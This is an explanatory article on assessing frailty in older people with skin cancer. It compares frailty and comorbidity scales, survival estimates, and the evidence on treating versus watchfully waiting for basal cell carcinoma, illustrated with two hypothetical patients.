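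Screening tests identify people who may be frail, while other scales measure how frail or ill they are. The Clinical Frailty Scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). A clinician chooses the description that best matches how the patient was managing about two weeks ago, before any sudden illness. Someone who scores 3 has well-controlled medical problems, someone who scores 5 needs help with things like shopping and heavier housework, and someone who scores 7 depends on others for all personal care. Researchers usually set the threshold for frailty at 4 or 5.

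The Katz index covers six basic activities: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, getting out of a bed or chair, continence and eating. Patients score one point for each activity they manage alone, so 6 means full independence.

The Karnofsky scale runs from 0 (dead) to 100 (no complaints), usually in steps of ten. *Health-related quality of life, functional impairment and comorbidity*, a study of people with kidney disease, describes its three main bands. People who score above 70 can carry on normal activity, those who score from 50 to 70 can live at home with some help, and those who score 40 or below need the equivalent of institutional care.

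The Charlson index counts illnesses rather than measuring abilities. Most conditions on its list, such as a past heart attack, heart failure or dementia, score one point, and a few, such as cancer that has spread, score up to six. The age-adjusted version adds a point for each decade from the fifties onwards, so people in their eighties get four extra points and people in their nineties get five.

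Suppose A spends her days in a chair, can still feed herself but needs help with everything else, takes five medicines, is thin and has recently lost 2 kg. She and B would score roughly as follows:

| Tool | Worse scores | Cut-off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G8 | lower | 14 or less | 4.5 | 14 |
| VES-13 | higher | 3 or more | at least 9 | 2 |
| Clinical Frailty Scale | higher | 4 or 5 and above | 7 | 3 |
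| Katz | lower | 4 or less | 1 | 6 |
| Karnofsky | lower | 40 or less | 40 or less | 80 |
| Age-adjusted Charlson | higher | 7 or more | 6 | 6 |

Most of the scales separate A and B clearly, but the Charlson index gives both six points. A gets five for age and one for dementia, which counts the same whether she forgets names or no longer recognises her family. B gets four for age, one for his heart attack and one for diabetes. A clinic that used only this index would treat them as having the same outlook.

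The Charlson cut-off comes from *Comorbidity scores associated with limited life expectancy in the very elderly with nonmelanoma skin cancer* (Rogers, Connolly and colleagues, 2018), a retrospective study of 488 patients aged 85 or over. Fewer than half of those who scored 7 or more survived four years. Patients who had Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon removes the tumour in layers and checks each one under a microscope, lived a median of 20 months longer than the others, although both groups had similar illnesses. The surgery is very unlikely to explain this, because these cancers rarely kill. More likely, the fitter patients had the surgery, and their doctors noticed something the index leaves out. Rogers and colleagues concluded that age and other illnesses are not enough to decide treatment.

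### From a score to a survival estimate

The most useful figures for A come from Vora, Connolly and colleagues (2020), in *Functional status and survival in patients ≥85 years of age who have keratinocyte carcinoma*. They reviewed the records of 238 people aged 85 or over who came to one centre with a BCC or SCC. The table gives the share still alive after two years, with the figures for high scores as Van Coile and colleagues report them:

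| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 37% (40 or less) | 75% |
| Katz | 53% (4 or less) | 79% |

Patients with a Karnofsky score of 40 or less were more than twice as likely as high scorers to die within two years. But a doctor who expected every low scorer to die in that time and every high scorer to survive would have been wrong about 37 in every 100 low scorers and 25 in every 100 high scorers.

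Based on these figures, A's chance of living two more years is between about a third and a half. It is probably at the lower end or below, because she scores 1 on the Katz index, well under the cut-off of 4, and her dementia is advanced. Her doctor might tell the family to expect between a few months and two or three years, and make clear that this could be wrong.

B needs a longer-range estimate, and the free website ePrognosis has calculators for this. One, the Lee index, adds up points for age, sex, weight, smoking, a few illnesses and difficulty with four everyday tasks. B would score about 9, and people who score 10 or less have at least a 72% chance of being alive in four years. The index does not suit A, because its developers used data from people living in the community.

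Bergerot and colleagues recommend answering "no" to any question about cancer in a life expectancy calculator. The calculator then estimates how long the patient would live without the cancer, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether the cancer will have time to cause harm. For patients outside the United States and Canada, such as B, they prefer the Suemoto index, which predicts death within ten years and is based partly on data from England. Where no calculator fits, they suggest life tables, preferably ones that divide people of the same age into four groups by general health. Their recommendation to use these tools is strong for predicting death but weak for improving decisions or outcomes.

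As with a biopsy, a more precise estimate of life expectancy is unnecessary if it would not change the plan, for example if B's doctor would advise surgery whether B had four years left or twelve. Choosing between treatment and waiting includes comparing the estimate with the time to benefit.

### How well the scales predict

Pearce and colleagues combined many studies and found that frail patients died at a rate 68% higher than others. If 20 in every 100 patients who were not frail died within a year, about 31 in every 100 frail patients would die in that time, but most would still be alive. Frail patients also had roughly double the odds of an unplanned hospital stay. But all these patients were having or being considered for cancer drugs, and most had advanced cancer, so the figures may not apply to people with a BCC.

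Results for other treatments are mixed. In people having a heart valve replaced through a catheter, *Superiority of the Rockwood Clinical Frailty Scale* found that the Clinical Frailty Scale, the Katz index and the Karnofsky scale all predicted survival, and favoured the Clinical Frailty Scale. For bowel cancer surgery, *The prevalence and prognostic value of frailty screening measures* found a link between frailty and survival in two of three studies.

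The most relevant negative result comes from *The value of primary and adjuvant radiotherapy for cutaneous squamous cell carcinomas*, a study of older people who had radiotherapy for SCC of the head and neck. Neither the Karnofsky scale nor the Charlson index predicted how long they lived. This may be because most of them were in fairly good condition for their age, and a scale cannot separate people who nearly all have similar scores. The scales might also fail to predict survival in a skin clinic if its frailest patients never come. They would probably be most useful for people like A, whom the GP may not have referred.

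### What the trials of geriatric assessment found

The best evidence that geriatric assessment helps people with cancer comes from two American trials, GAP70+ and GAIN. Both concerned drug treatment, not skin surgery.

In the GAP70+ trial, published as *Evaluation of geriatric assessment and management on the toxic effects of cancer treatment* (2021), Supriya Mohile and colleagues enrolled 718 people aged 70 or over who had incurable cancer and at least one problem on geriatric assessment, and who were about to start a new treatment. All the patients had the assessment. The researchers randomised 40 groups of community cancer practices, and doctors in half of the groups received a summary with recommendations for each patient. According to a later analysis, *Effects of a Geriatric Assessment Intervention on Patient-Reported Symptomatic Toxicity*, the other doctors received only an alert if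 a patient screened positive for depression or cognitive impairment.

Over three months, 51% of patients whose doctors received the summary had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 71% of those whose doctors did not. Falls were also less common, at 12% compared with 21%.

GAIN took place at one cancer centre in California and included 605 people aged 65 or over who were starting chemotherapy. A team with training in geriatrics reviewed the assessments of two-thirds of them, and a nurse practitioner on the team then arranged help such as physiotherapy or a change of medicines. For the rest, the researchers only sent the results to the patient's cancer doctor. Severe side effects occurred in 50.5% of the patients whose assessments the team reviewed and 60.6% of the others. Hospital admissions and survival did not differ significantly. A small Indian study, *Effectiveness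 of a Geriatric Assessment-Driven Intervention (GAIN)*, later tested the same approach. Severe side effects occurred in 17 of the 35 patients who received it and 26 of the 35 who had ordinary care.

In GAIN, the team acted on 76.8% of the possible recommendations, while doctors in the comparison group, who had the same kind of information, acted on only 12.5%. *Geriatric Assessment in Oncology*, a review of the field, describes two earlier pilot trials in which handing over the assessment results without a plan for acting on them did not reduce side effects. A skin clinic that adds a frailty score to its referral form can therefore expect little benefit unless someone is responsible for responding to it.

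These trials probably overstate how much assessment could help A and B. Chemotherapy causes severe side effects in most older patients, and doctors can often lower the dose or choose a milder drug. Removing a small skin cancer under local anaesthetic is much less dangerous, so there is less harm to prevent. The trial patients were also younger than A and B, averaging 77 in GAP70+ and 72 in GAIN. Assessment may still help with other problems. It might show that one of A's medicines makes her drowsy, or that she has pain nobody has noticed, and dealing with either could help her more than any procedure on her back.

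### What software can calculate

Software can easily collect the answers and add up the scores. *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Shanghai where 211 older people with breast cancer completed an assessment in a smartphone program before surgery. The assessment still took a good deal of staff time. Specialist nurses helped patients one to one, and explained the questions and recorded the answers for people with cognitive impairment. Clinicians assigned two of the nine scores. A could not use such a program, so someone who looks after her would have to answer for her.

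A frailty index uses information already in a patient's health record. GPs in England have one called the electronic frailty index. It checks the record for 36 problems, including heart failure, falls, hearing loss and being housebound, and divides the number it finds by 36. A result above 0.12 counts as mild frailty, above 0.24 as moderate and above 0.36 as severe. The index costs almost nothing to run and can cover every older patient in a practice overnight.

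Its weakness is that it treats unrecorded problems as absent. Suppose A has 14 of the 36 problems. If all 14 are on her record, her score is 0.39, which indicates severe frailty. If she recently moved to her care home and her new practice has entered only eight, her score is 0.22, which indicates mild frailty. Such gaps are unlikely to be random, because people who rarely see a doctor or struggle to describe their symptoms have less complete records and so look healthier than they are. Patients can also look frailer than they are if a problem stays on the record long after they have recovered.

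Machine-learning programs can predict the chance of death within a set period from many more items, such as blood results, prescriptions and hospital admissions. One test of such a program is calibration, or how well its predicted risks match what happens. If it gives 1,000 people a 30% risk of dying within two years and 300 of them die in that time, it is well calibrated for that group, but it has not identified which 300 will die. A doctor who withheld treatment from all 1,000 because they were "likely to die soon" would be wrong about 700 of them.

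A program can also be well calibrated overall but inaccurate for particular groups. Suppose 500 of those 1,000 people have full records and 100 of them die, while the other 500 have sparse records and 200 of them die. The average risk is still 30%, but the program has overestimated the risk for the first group (20%) and underestimated it for the second (40%). Before using a program, a clinic should ask for its calibration in people over 85, care home residents and people with sparse records. It should also check which patients' data the developers used to train it. A program trained on hospital inpatients may overestimate the risk for B, who walked into an outpatient clinic.

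The period a prediction covers also matters. A prediction of death within six months could help a doctor decide whether A should have a biopsy, but it is little use for B, who needs an estimate over several years. None of the skin cancer studies described above tested an automated frailty or mortality score, so there is not yet a good reason to prefer one to a Katz score, which a nurse can work out in two minutes.

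Better programs might narrow the gap, especially if they could read doctors' and nurses' notes, which often describe daily function. But some of the most useful information does not exist until somebody asks for it. *An Unsupervised Machine Learning Approach* applied machine learning to GAP70+ data, starting with the symptoms that 706 patients had reported on a questionnaire.

For now, an automated score is probably best used as a prompt to ask about frailty. If a referral arrives with a high score, the dermatologist could ring the care home before booking A for a biopsy. A low score should not stop anyone from asking, because the record may just be incomplete.

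### Danger in both directions

Ignoring frailty can lead to overtreatment. Mohile told the National Cancer Institute that doctors had historically worried about undertreating older people, but those with ageing-related conditions and advanced cancer were probably getting too much treatment. In *Ethics of overtreatment and undertreatment in older adults with cancer*, DuMontier, Dale and colleagues (2025) consulted 13 experts in medical ethics, who agreed that it is usually unethical to recommend treatment to an older person with cancer without a formal assessment of frailty. This is the opinion of a small North American panel, and it does not specify how thorough the assessment should be. For a small BCC, a short scale and a few questions should be enough.

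But calling someone frail can also lead to undertreatment. In *Assessment of Functionality in Elderly Patients When Determining Appropriate Treatment for Nonmelanoma Skin Cancers*, medical assistants gave Karnofsky scores to 203 people aged 75 or over whose tumours met the criteria for Mohs surgery. Dermatologists chose less invasive treatment for those with low scores. This may well have been good judgement, but comparing the treatments chosen cannot show whether the patients were better off. In *Frailty in Very Elderly Patients is Not Associated with Adverse Surgical or Oncological Outcomes*, a study of soft tissue cancers of the limbs in people over 80, the frailest patients tended not to have surgery. The good results in its title therefore come mostly from patients whom surgeons had already judged fit enough, and do not show how the others would have done with surgery.

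Leaving frailty out does not protect older patients either, because doctors may rely on age instead. In the Shanghai study, the specialists who recommended treatment after surgery did not see the geriatric assessments, which could have helped them tell fit patients from frail ones. They advised chemotherapy for 54% of patients in their sixties but only 3 of the 22 aged 80 or over. Eight of those 22 had passed the VES-13 screen. This does not prove undertreatment, because some may have had tumours that did not need chemotherapy.

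A label can also spread from one document to the next. B's G8 score of 14 might appear in a letter as "positive frailty screen", and the next doctor might shorten that to "frail 84-year-old". A surgeon reading this could offer him observation for a tumour beside his eye, although he does his own shopping and will probably live at least four more years. The doctor writing the letter should name the tool, give the date and describe what he can do. "G8 14 out of 17, lives independently, walks to the shops" takes only a few more words and is much harder to misread.

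The label is accurate for A, but it does not settle her treatment. If her lesion became painful, her frailty would be a reason to choose a simple treatment, not to leave her in pain. DuMontier and colleagues also count it as undertreatment when doctors fail to help with problems found in a geriatric assessment, whatever they do about the cancer.

Frailty can change, too. If B came to the clinic a week after a hospital stay for pneumonia, he might need help to wash and dress, and his Katz score could be 4 instead of 6. A doctor who did not know him would see a frail old man and might rule out surgery. His BCC is growing slowly, so the doctor could usually wait a few weeks and assess him again.

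## What happens when a basal cell carcinoma is treated or left alone

Treatment removes most basal cell carcinomas for good. Left alone, the common types grow by about a millimetre a year on average, and about half didn't grow during the months researchers watched them. Studies of treatment cover more than 100,000 tumours, but the evidence on waiting comes mostly from 89 patients at one Dutch hospital.

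### The main treatments

In an excision, a surgeon numbs the skin, cuts out the tumour with a few millimetres of normal-looking skin around it, and stitches the wound. A pathologist later checks whether any tumour reaches the cut edge. In Mohs surgery, which doctors use mostly on the face, the surgeon does this check while the patient waits. Curettage is quicker. The doctor scrapes the tumour out, usually burns the base with an electric current, and leaves the wound to heal without stitches.

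The other treatments don't involve cutting. Imiquimod is a cream that prompts the immune system to attack the tumour, and patients usually apply it at home five days a week for six weeks. In photodynamic therapy, a clinician applies a cream that makes the tumour sensitive to light, waits about three hours and then shines a bright lamp on it. Radiotherapy kills the tumour with radiation, usually in small doses over many sessions.

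### How often the tumour comes back

*Recurrence of Basal Cell Carcinoma across Different Treatment Modalities* (Sieborg, Wenande and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these treatments using a Danish national registry. It covered 131,119 nodular and superficial BCCs that dermatologists treated in their own practices between 2014 and 2024.

The registry study does not cover Mohs surgery or radiotherapy, but two older randomised trials tested these on facial tumours. In *Surgical excision versus Mohs' micrographic surgery for basal cell carcinoma of the face* (2014), van Loo and colleagues found that 4.4% of previously untreated tumours came back within ten years of Mohs surgery and 12.2% within ten years of ordinary excision, a difference that could be due to chance. Among tumours that had already come back once, the figures were 3.9% and 13.5%, a difference less likely to be due to chance.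 In *Basal cell carcinoma of the face* (1997), Avril and colleagues found that treatment failed within four years in 7.5% of patients who had radiotherapy and 0.7% of those who had surgery.

The table puts these figures beside what each treatment usually involves, though clinics vary.

| Treatment | Recurrence | Usual visits | Main burdens for an old patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision | 12% to 17% in 8 years | One, and another to remove stitches | A wound to keep clean and dry, bleeding |
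| Mohs surgery | 4.4% in 10 years (face) | One, often lasting hours | Lying still, long waits, repeated injections |
| Curettage | Nodular 25%, superficial 16%, in 8 years | One | An open wound for several weeks |
| Imiquimod | Nodular 15%, superficial 11%, in 2 years | Two or three | Six weeks of cream, sore and crusted skin |
| Photodynamic therapy | 36% to 37% in 8 years | Two long ones | Pain under the lamp |
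| Radiotherapy | 7.5% in 4 years (face) | From a few to about 30 | Repeated travel, sore skin |

The Danish percentages are probably too high. Sieborg and colleagues had to leave out 57,544 tumours because the registry had no follow-up data for them, and patients who notice nothing wrong are less likely to come back. Suppose the tumour returns in 10 of every 100 patients, and all 10 see the dermatologist again but only 45 of the other 90 do. The dermatologist will count 10 recurrences among 55 patients, or 18% instead of 10%. The median follow-up was only about a year, so the eight-year figures depend on the small minority who kept attending. In earlier studies that Sieborg and colleagues cite, 0.8% to 8.4% of tumours came back within five years of a complete excision.

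The ranking of the treatments is probably more reliable than the percentages. Sieborg and colleagues adjusted for factors including the patient's age and the tumour's size and site. They found that, compared with curettage, the recurrence rate for nodular tumours was 20% lower after excision, 22% higher after imiquimod and 74% higher after freezing. For superficial tumours, excision and curettage did about equally well, and photodynamic therapy did worst. But dermatologists chose the treatments, and may have accepted a higher risk of recurrence in patients who wanted a smaller scar or easier treatment.

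If A has a superficial BCC that needs treatment, a quick scrape should therefore work about as well for her as an excision. She may well die within two years, so differences that appear after eight years hardly matter to her. They matter to B, who has a good chance of living long enough to see a recurrence and whose lesion is on the face, where the risk is higher.

The Danish team also trained a machine-learning program to predict which tumours would return within two years. Given one tumour that returned and one that did not, it identified the one that returned about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of its strongest predictors of recurrence was living close to a dermatology clinic. Living near a clinic is very unlikely to make a tumour grow back, so the program was probably predicting partly which patients get examined. A clinic that used such a program to plan follow-up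 could give more appointments to people who already attend and fewer to those who struggle to get there.

Sometimes the pathologist finds tumour at the cut edge, and the surgeon has to decide whether to operate again. The older studies that Sieborg and colleagues cite give recurrence rates of 30% to 41% after an incomplete excision. *Postoperative Margin Management After Conventional Excision* reports much lower rates for facial BCCs removed without clear edges: 7.7% in patients who were only monitored and 5.9% in those who had a second operation. The numbers were small and surgeons reoperated on the more worrying cases, so these rates do not show that monitoring is as good as a second operation. But remaining cancer was found in only a minority of the second operations, which is a good reason to hesitate before putting a frail patient through one.

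### What treatment involves for an old patient

Skin surgery is safe for most older people, and its complications are usually minor. AJMC's *Keratinocyte skin cancer surgery considered safe, effective in older patients* describes a study in which 58% of complications were wounds that came open, and these typically healed without further treatment. Newer blood thinners raised the risk of complications even though patients stopped taking them 24 hours before surgery.

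According to Dermatology Times, Van Winden's study of older people who had surgery for a BCC on the head or neck found that treatment felt more burdensome to women, people who needed help with everyday tasks, those taking many medicines and those with larger tumours. *Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient*, which cites the same study, gives the odds of a complication as five times as high after a reconstruction as after simple stitching. If B waited until his tumour needed a reconstruction, his operation would probably be larger and riskier.

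Mohs surgery has the best cure rate, but *Skin Cancer Epidemics in the Elderly as An Emerging Issue* warns that frail patients tolerate long procedures poorly. B could probably sit through a morning of surgery, but A probably could not, because she would not understand why she had to keep still.

Radiotherapy is a valid alternative to surgery for people who cannot have an operation or do not want one, especially older patients, according to *European consensus-based interdisciplinary guideline for diagnosis and treatment of basal cell carcinoma* (Peris, Fargnoli and colleagues, 2023). But it can involve the most travelling. *A SHort course Accelerated RadiatiON therapy (SHARON) dose-escalation trial* notes that conventional courses for small lesions take six weeks and that older patients are much less likely to complete them. Doctors can give fewer, larger doses instead, which seem to control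 the tumour with tolerable side effects.

A could have imiquimod in her care home, but staff would have to apply it about 30 times, and it works by inflaming the skin. Someone with advanced dementia may find six weeks of soreness she can't explain worse than one injection and a few minutes of scraping.

Researchers often use the Dermatology Life Quality Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 (no effect on daily life) to 30, to measure what patients gain from treatment. *Dermatology-Related Quality of Life Measured with the Dermatology Life Quality Index* pooled several studies and found an average score of 3.76 in people with an untreated BCC, a mild effect. *Changes in Quality of Life After Treatment for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer* followed 169 patients, most with a BCC, whose average score fell from 2.29 before treatment to 0.34 three months later.

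Dermatologists usually treat a change of about 4 points as the smallest that matters to a patient, and the average patient in that study started with a score too low to improve by that much. Patients whose tumours bleed or hurt every day may still gain a great deal, which the average doesn't show. The average also leaves out the problems that treatment prevents years later, and preventing those is the main reason to operate on B.

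### Treatment in patients who may not live long

Eleni Linos, a dermatologist, has led two studies of whether doctors treat these cancers differently when a patient may not live long. The first, *Treatment of Nonfatal Conditions at the End of Life* (Linos, Parvataneni and colleagues, 2013), followed 1,360 people with 1,739 BCCs or squamous cell carcinomas (SCCs) at two clinics in San Francisco. Of these people, 332 had a limited life expectancy, defined as being 85 or older or scoring at least 3 on the Charlson index.

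*Treatment of Nonmelanoma Skin Cancer at End of Life* (Socha, 2013) reports that doctors treated tumours in people with a limited life expectancy almost the same way as tumours overall. They operated on 70.1% of the tumours in these people and 68.7% of all tumours, and left only 3.3% and 3.1% untreated. In both groups, 3.7% of the tumours came back within five years. By then, 43.3% of the people with a limited life expectancy had died, none of them from these skin cancers. Fourteen had a recurrence, and nine of those soon died of something else.

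Complications were somewhat more common in people with a limited life expectancy (20.2%) than in other patients (14.9%), and included poor wound healing, numbness and itching (Healio, 2013). Some of these complications are minor, and part of the difference may arise because the people with a limited life expectancy had larger tumours, more often in the middle of the face. The study also had too few untreated patients to show how many people would have had itching or a sore that did not heal without treatment.

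These results show that many patients were treated for a cancer that was never likely to kill them, but not that the treatment was wrong. More than half of the people with a limited life expectancy were still alive after five years, which is long enough for an untreated tumour to become a nuisance. Linos concluded that doctors should always treat tumours that are bothersome or medically dangerous, whatever the patient's age, but that treatment may not be best for everyone whose tumour causes no symptoms. On that view, doctors would treat B because of where his lesion is, while A's case would remain open.

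Her second study, *Skin Cancer in U.S. Elderly Adults* (2016), used a national survey linked to insurance records to examine 9,653 treatments in 2,702 people aged 65 or over between 1992 and 2012. Of these treatments, 19% were Mohs surgery, 42% were excision and 39% were curettage, and the shares did not differ between people with limited and normal life expectancy. Even among people in their last year of life, 15% had Mohs surgery, the most intensive of the three.

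The study included only people who had treatment, so it could not have detected whether doctors were leaving more tumours alone in the frailest patients. It does show that once doctors decided to treat, they did not usually choose a gentler treatment for people who were dying. Some of those people may have needed the more intensive surgery, for example because a tumour was painful.

Mohs surgeons objected to the 2013 study, according to The Hospitalist, which also describes later research on 1,181 people over 85 referred for Mohs surgery. Of these, 91.3% had the surgery. They had better physical function than those who did not and were more likely to have a facial tumour. The surgeons' most common reason for operating was that the patient wanted a high cure rate. Together with the study in which dermatologists chose simpler treatment for patients with low Karnofsky scores, this suggests that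 some specialists take function into account. But the later research included only people whom another doctor had already referred to a surgeon.

The same article describes a case that shows harm the averages don't capture. Christina Prather, a geriatrician, said a clinician insisted on removing a lesion from her 97-year-old grandfather's forehead, although he had cognitive impairment and took blood thinners. The wound never quite healed, and caring for it took up much of her family's life for the next few years. She now thinks the operation was unnecessary.

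### What untreated tumours do

The main evidence on waiting comes from *Evaluation of Watchful Waiting and Tumor Behavior* (van Winden, Hetterschijt and colleagues, 2021), a study of 89 patients at a hospital in Nijmegen who had left at least one BCC untreated for three months or more. They had 280 BCCs in total, and their median age was 83. The typical tumour was 9.5 mm across, about the size of A's and B's, and about half of the tumours were on the head or neck.

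For 83% of the patients, the reasons for waiting included their health or preferences, such as severe frailty or a more pressing illness. Many also had a tumour that did not bother them, or practical problems such as getting to the hospital.

Over a median of nine months, 53% of the tumours did not grow. The growth of the rest depended mostly on the type of BCC:

| Type of BCC | Average growth in a year | Range expected for 8 in 10 tumours |
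|---|---|---|
| Partly or wholly infiltrative or micronodular | 4.46 mm | 1.42 to 7.46 mm of growth |
| Nodular or superficial only, or not biopsied | 1.06 mm | 1.79 mm of shrinkage to 4.28 mm of growth |

Micronodular BCC is a less common type that grows in small, scattered nests. If A's lesion is nodular or superficial, it will probably be about 10 mm wide in a year, though 13 mm would not be surprising. If it is infiltrative, it could easily reach 13 or 14 mm and might pass 16. Some of the apparent shrinkage is probably measurement error, because the edge of a BCC is often hard to see.

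Neither the tumour's initial size nor its location predicted how fast it grew. The most useful predictor of growth is therefore the tumour's type, which DERM does not report. A dermatologist can often guess the type by looking, but a biopsy is more reliable.

Even a biopsy can be wrong, because it usually samples only part of the tumour. *Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient* reports that eight tumours in the Dutch study were mistaken for low-risk BCCs. When surgeons removed them, six turned out to be partly infiltrative and two were SCCs. A doctor who leaves a tumour alone should therefore treat unexpectedly fast growth as a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong.

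Most of the tumours caused no symptoms at the start, and about 8% developed new symptoms, such as bleeding or itching. Nobody died of a BCC. But waiting was often temporary, and 54 patients had treatment for 107 of the tumours after a median of seven months. Some were treated because the tumour had become a burden or looked likely to, and others because their reason for waiting no longer applied, for instance when another illness improved.

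Only three of those 107 tumours needed a larger operation than doctors would have expected at the start, such as a reconstruction instead of simple stitching. This is reassuring for someone who wants to put off surgery for a few months. It is weaker evidence for leaving a tumour for good, because nobody operated on the other 173, and some of those might also have needed a larger operation by then.

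### How far to trust the Dutch results

In her accompanying editorial, *Clinical Evidence on "Watchful Waiting" in Basal Cell Carcinoma* (2021), the dermatologist Mackenzie Wehner found the study's results encouraging but objected that this was not active surveillance. As The Hospitalist quotes her, the researchers did not enrol patients in advance and see them "at set times", and had not agreed rules beforehand for when to recommend treatment. Doctors cannot tell from this study how often to examine a patient or how much growth should lead to an operation.

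The objection is strong, and the short follow-up makes it stronger. BCCs that cause damage often take years to do so. Nine months is long enough to show that most of these tumours are not growing fast, but B may live another ten years. Multiplying 1.06 mm by ten assumes the tumour would keep growing at the same rate, and the study can't show whether it would.

Selection probably makes waiting look safer than it is. Patients and doctors were presumably less willing to wait if a tumour already looked threatening. The study also left out any tumour treated in its first three months, which would include some of the fastest-growing ones. Later, when a growing tumour led to an operation, it dropped out of the untreated group, leaving the slower-growing ones.

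Judging by other small studies, it seems fairly safe to say that about half of untreated BCCs show no growth over a year or so. *Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient* cites one study in which 49% of 39 tumours grew over an average of nearly 16 months, and another in which 47% of 124 did. None of these studies compared similar treated and untreated patients, so they can't show which group ended up better off.

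Treatment is often easy, which also weakens the case for waiting. According to the limbic's report on Wehner's editorial, patients typically tolerate BCC treatment well. A healthy 84-year-old with a small BCC on his back might spend half an hour having it removed and never think about it again. If he waited, he would have an examination every three to six months, as the Dutch team recommends, and within a few years the examinations could take more of his time than the operation. The case for waiting is strongest in people like A, for whom even a simple procedure is hard and who may not live long enough to need it.

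### A man for whom waiting was a mistake

*Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient* describes a man in his mid-seventies with multiple system atrophy, a progressive disease of the nervous system. A dermatologist had biopsied a BCC on his right ear three years earlier and recommended waiting because of his illness and the COVID-19 pandemic. The tumour grew, became tender, ulcerated and began to bleed. By the time he saw new doctors, it measured 4 by 3 cm, covered much of the ear and had reached the face in front of it.

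He depended on oxygen through a tube under his nose and had to wear a mask, so he and his wife worried about the practical effects of losing a large part of the ear. Radiotherapy that preserved the ear's appearance would have taken more sessions than he could travel to. He chose Mohs surgery, but after four rounds of cutting he was in too much discomfort to go on. The surgeons closed the wound knowing that some tumour remained. The cancer was back six months later, and he had curettage followed by radiotherapy.

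The doctors who reported the case thought that early surgery might have spared him much of this. They are probably right, though nobody can know how he would have coped with an operation three years earlier. The case shows that a frail patient may live long enough to suffer from a slow-growing cancer, and may by then be less able to bear the treatment, but one case can't show how often waiting goes wrong.

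His tumour was a poor one to leave untreated because it was on the ear, where there is little spare skin and any BCC is high-risk under the US criteria. The report also describes no regular checks during those three years, although the authors recommend them. B's lesion is in a similarly awkward place, and this case should worry a doctor who wants to spare him surgery because of his age. It is less relevant to A, whose back has plenty of spare skin and whose carers would notice blood on her clothes.

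### Guidelines and the first trial

Guidelines still favour treatment. Surgery is the most effective way to prevent recurrence, according to BMJ Best Practice's *Management approach*, which cites the British, American and European guidelines. Wehner wrote in 2021 that no guideline recommended active surveillance of BCC as an evidence-based option, and the report on the man with the ear tumour made the same point in 2024. Vishal Patel, a Mohs surgeon who spoke at the same meeting as Prather, said guidelines still treated surgery as the standard "across the board" more than a decade after Linos's first study.

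Doctors may still choose to wait when a guideline does not recommend it, but that choice is harder to defend. A dermatologist who removes A's lesion is following the usual advice and will probably never have to explain why, while one who leaves it alone has to justify the decision to A's family, and perhaps again if the lesion starts to bleed.

*Overbehandeling van patiënten met basaalcelcarcinoom* (2022), an article in a Dutch medical journal, argues that overtreatment of BCC is common and that doctors should consider active surveillance more often. Powell, Dhesi and colleagues wrote *How do we avoid over-treating skin cancer in people with severe frailty* on behalf of the British Association of Dermatologists' guideline groups, so the people who draft the British advice are at least discussing the problem. In Radboudumc's *Treatment of most common skin cancer can sometimes wait*, Van Winden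 said that a larger follow-up study was still needed and that guidelines take a long time to develop.

Any new guideline would have to define which tumours are safe to watch. The Hospitalist reports that Linos and her colleague Mary-Margaret Chren have proposed a narrow definition. The BCC should cause no symptoms, measure less than 1 cm and be on the trunk or limbs, and the patient should have a working immune system. If A's lesion is a BCC, it meets this definition, but it is only 1 mm under the size limit.

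The University of Michigan is running a randomised trial of active surveillance (NCT06539468). *Active Surveillance for the Treatment of Low-Risk Basal Cell Carcinoma*, from the university's Rogel Cancer Center, describes a plan to enrol 200 people aged 65 or over. In one part, patients watch a video about surveillance and say how comfortable they would be with it. In the other, researchers randomly assign patients to a year of surveillance or to ordinary treatment, and those under surveillance can switch to treatment at any time. The trial mainly tests whether patients under surveillance are about as satisfied after a year as those who had treatment.

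The trial began in October 2024. When the University of Michigan Rogel Cancer Center last updated its entry, in April 2026, the trial was still recruiting and had a listed completion date of July 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

Even a good result would leave many questions unanswered. The one-year comparison may favour surveillance, because a year is long enough for patients to feel the burden of an operation but usually too short for them to feel the harm of an untreated BCC. The trial also accepts BCCs of any type up to 2 cm, including the infiltrative ones that grew about four times as fast in the Dutch study. With only 200 patients, it is unlikely to provide much evidence about rare but serious problems.

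The trial accepts only patients who can give informed consent, which rules out A, and only tumours on the trunk or limbs, which rules out B. People with advanced dementia may have the most to gain from leaving a small BCC alone, but their doctors will have to rely on results from patients who could consent.

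## Deciding with the patient or with someone who speaks for them

Patients who can decide for themselves should choose between treatment and waiting after a doctor has explained both and asked what matters to them. Leaflets can help explain the options, although studies have found only small benefits. If a patient can't decide, someone else has to work out what she would have wanted or what would be best for her. Relatives often guess wrong, and some ethicists have proposed software to predict the patient's choice.

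### The conversation

Suppose a dermatologist has examined B's lesion but has not yet taken a biopsy. She should start by saying what she thinks it is and how sure she is: it looks like a BCC, and a biopsy would confirm this and show the type. She should not just read out the software's label, because a lesion labelled "probable" BCC may well be something else.

She then has to explain what "cancer" means here. Crüts, Moermans and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Reported Outcomes in Multidisciplinary Care*, found that the word had frightened 76% of a group of patients with high-risk SCC. They cite another study in which 36.1% of people with a BCC were shocked by the diagnosis. The dermatologist could tell B that his cancer is very unlikely to spread or shorten his life, but will probably keep growing. She could add that there is little spare skin beside his eye. She would need to tell A's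 family that A's cancer may never trouble her.

Telling B that a BCC is not a skin cancer would be untrue, though some doctors may be tempted to avoid the word "cancer". He would see it in his hospital letters anyway. Karponis, Cardamone and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of a decision aid for the management of lentigo maligna*, wrote a leaflet for older and frail people with lentigo maligna, an abnormal patch of skin that occasionally turns into an invasive melanoma. The leaflet does state that lentigo maligna is not a skin cancer, because patients had been confused about what they had.

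The dermatologist should ask B what matters to him before recommending anything. The ethicists whom DuMontier and colleagues consulted agreed that it is usually unethical to recommend treatment before the patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, has had a chance to explain this. Specific questions, such as whether the lesion bothers him and who could help with a dressing, work better than asking about "values". B might reply that he looks after his wife and can't take a fortnight to recover, which would affect when he has an operation and perhaps which one.

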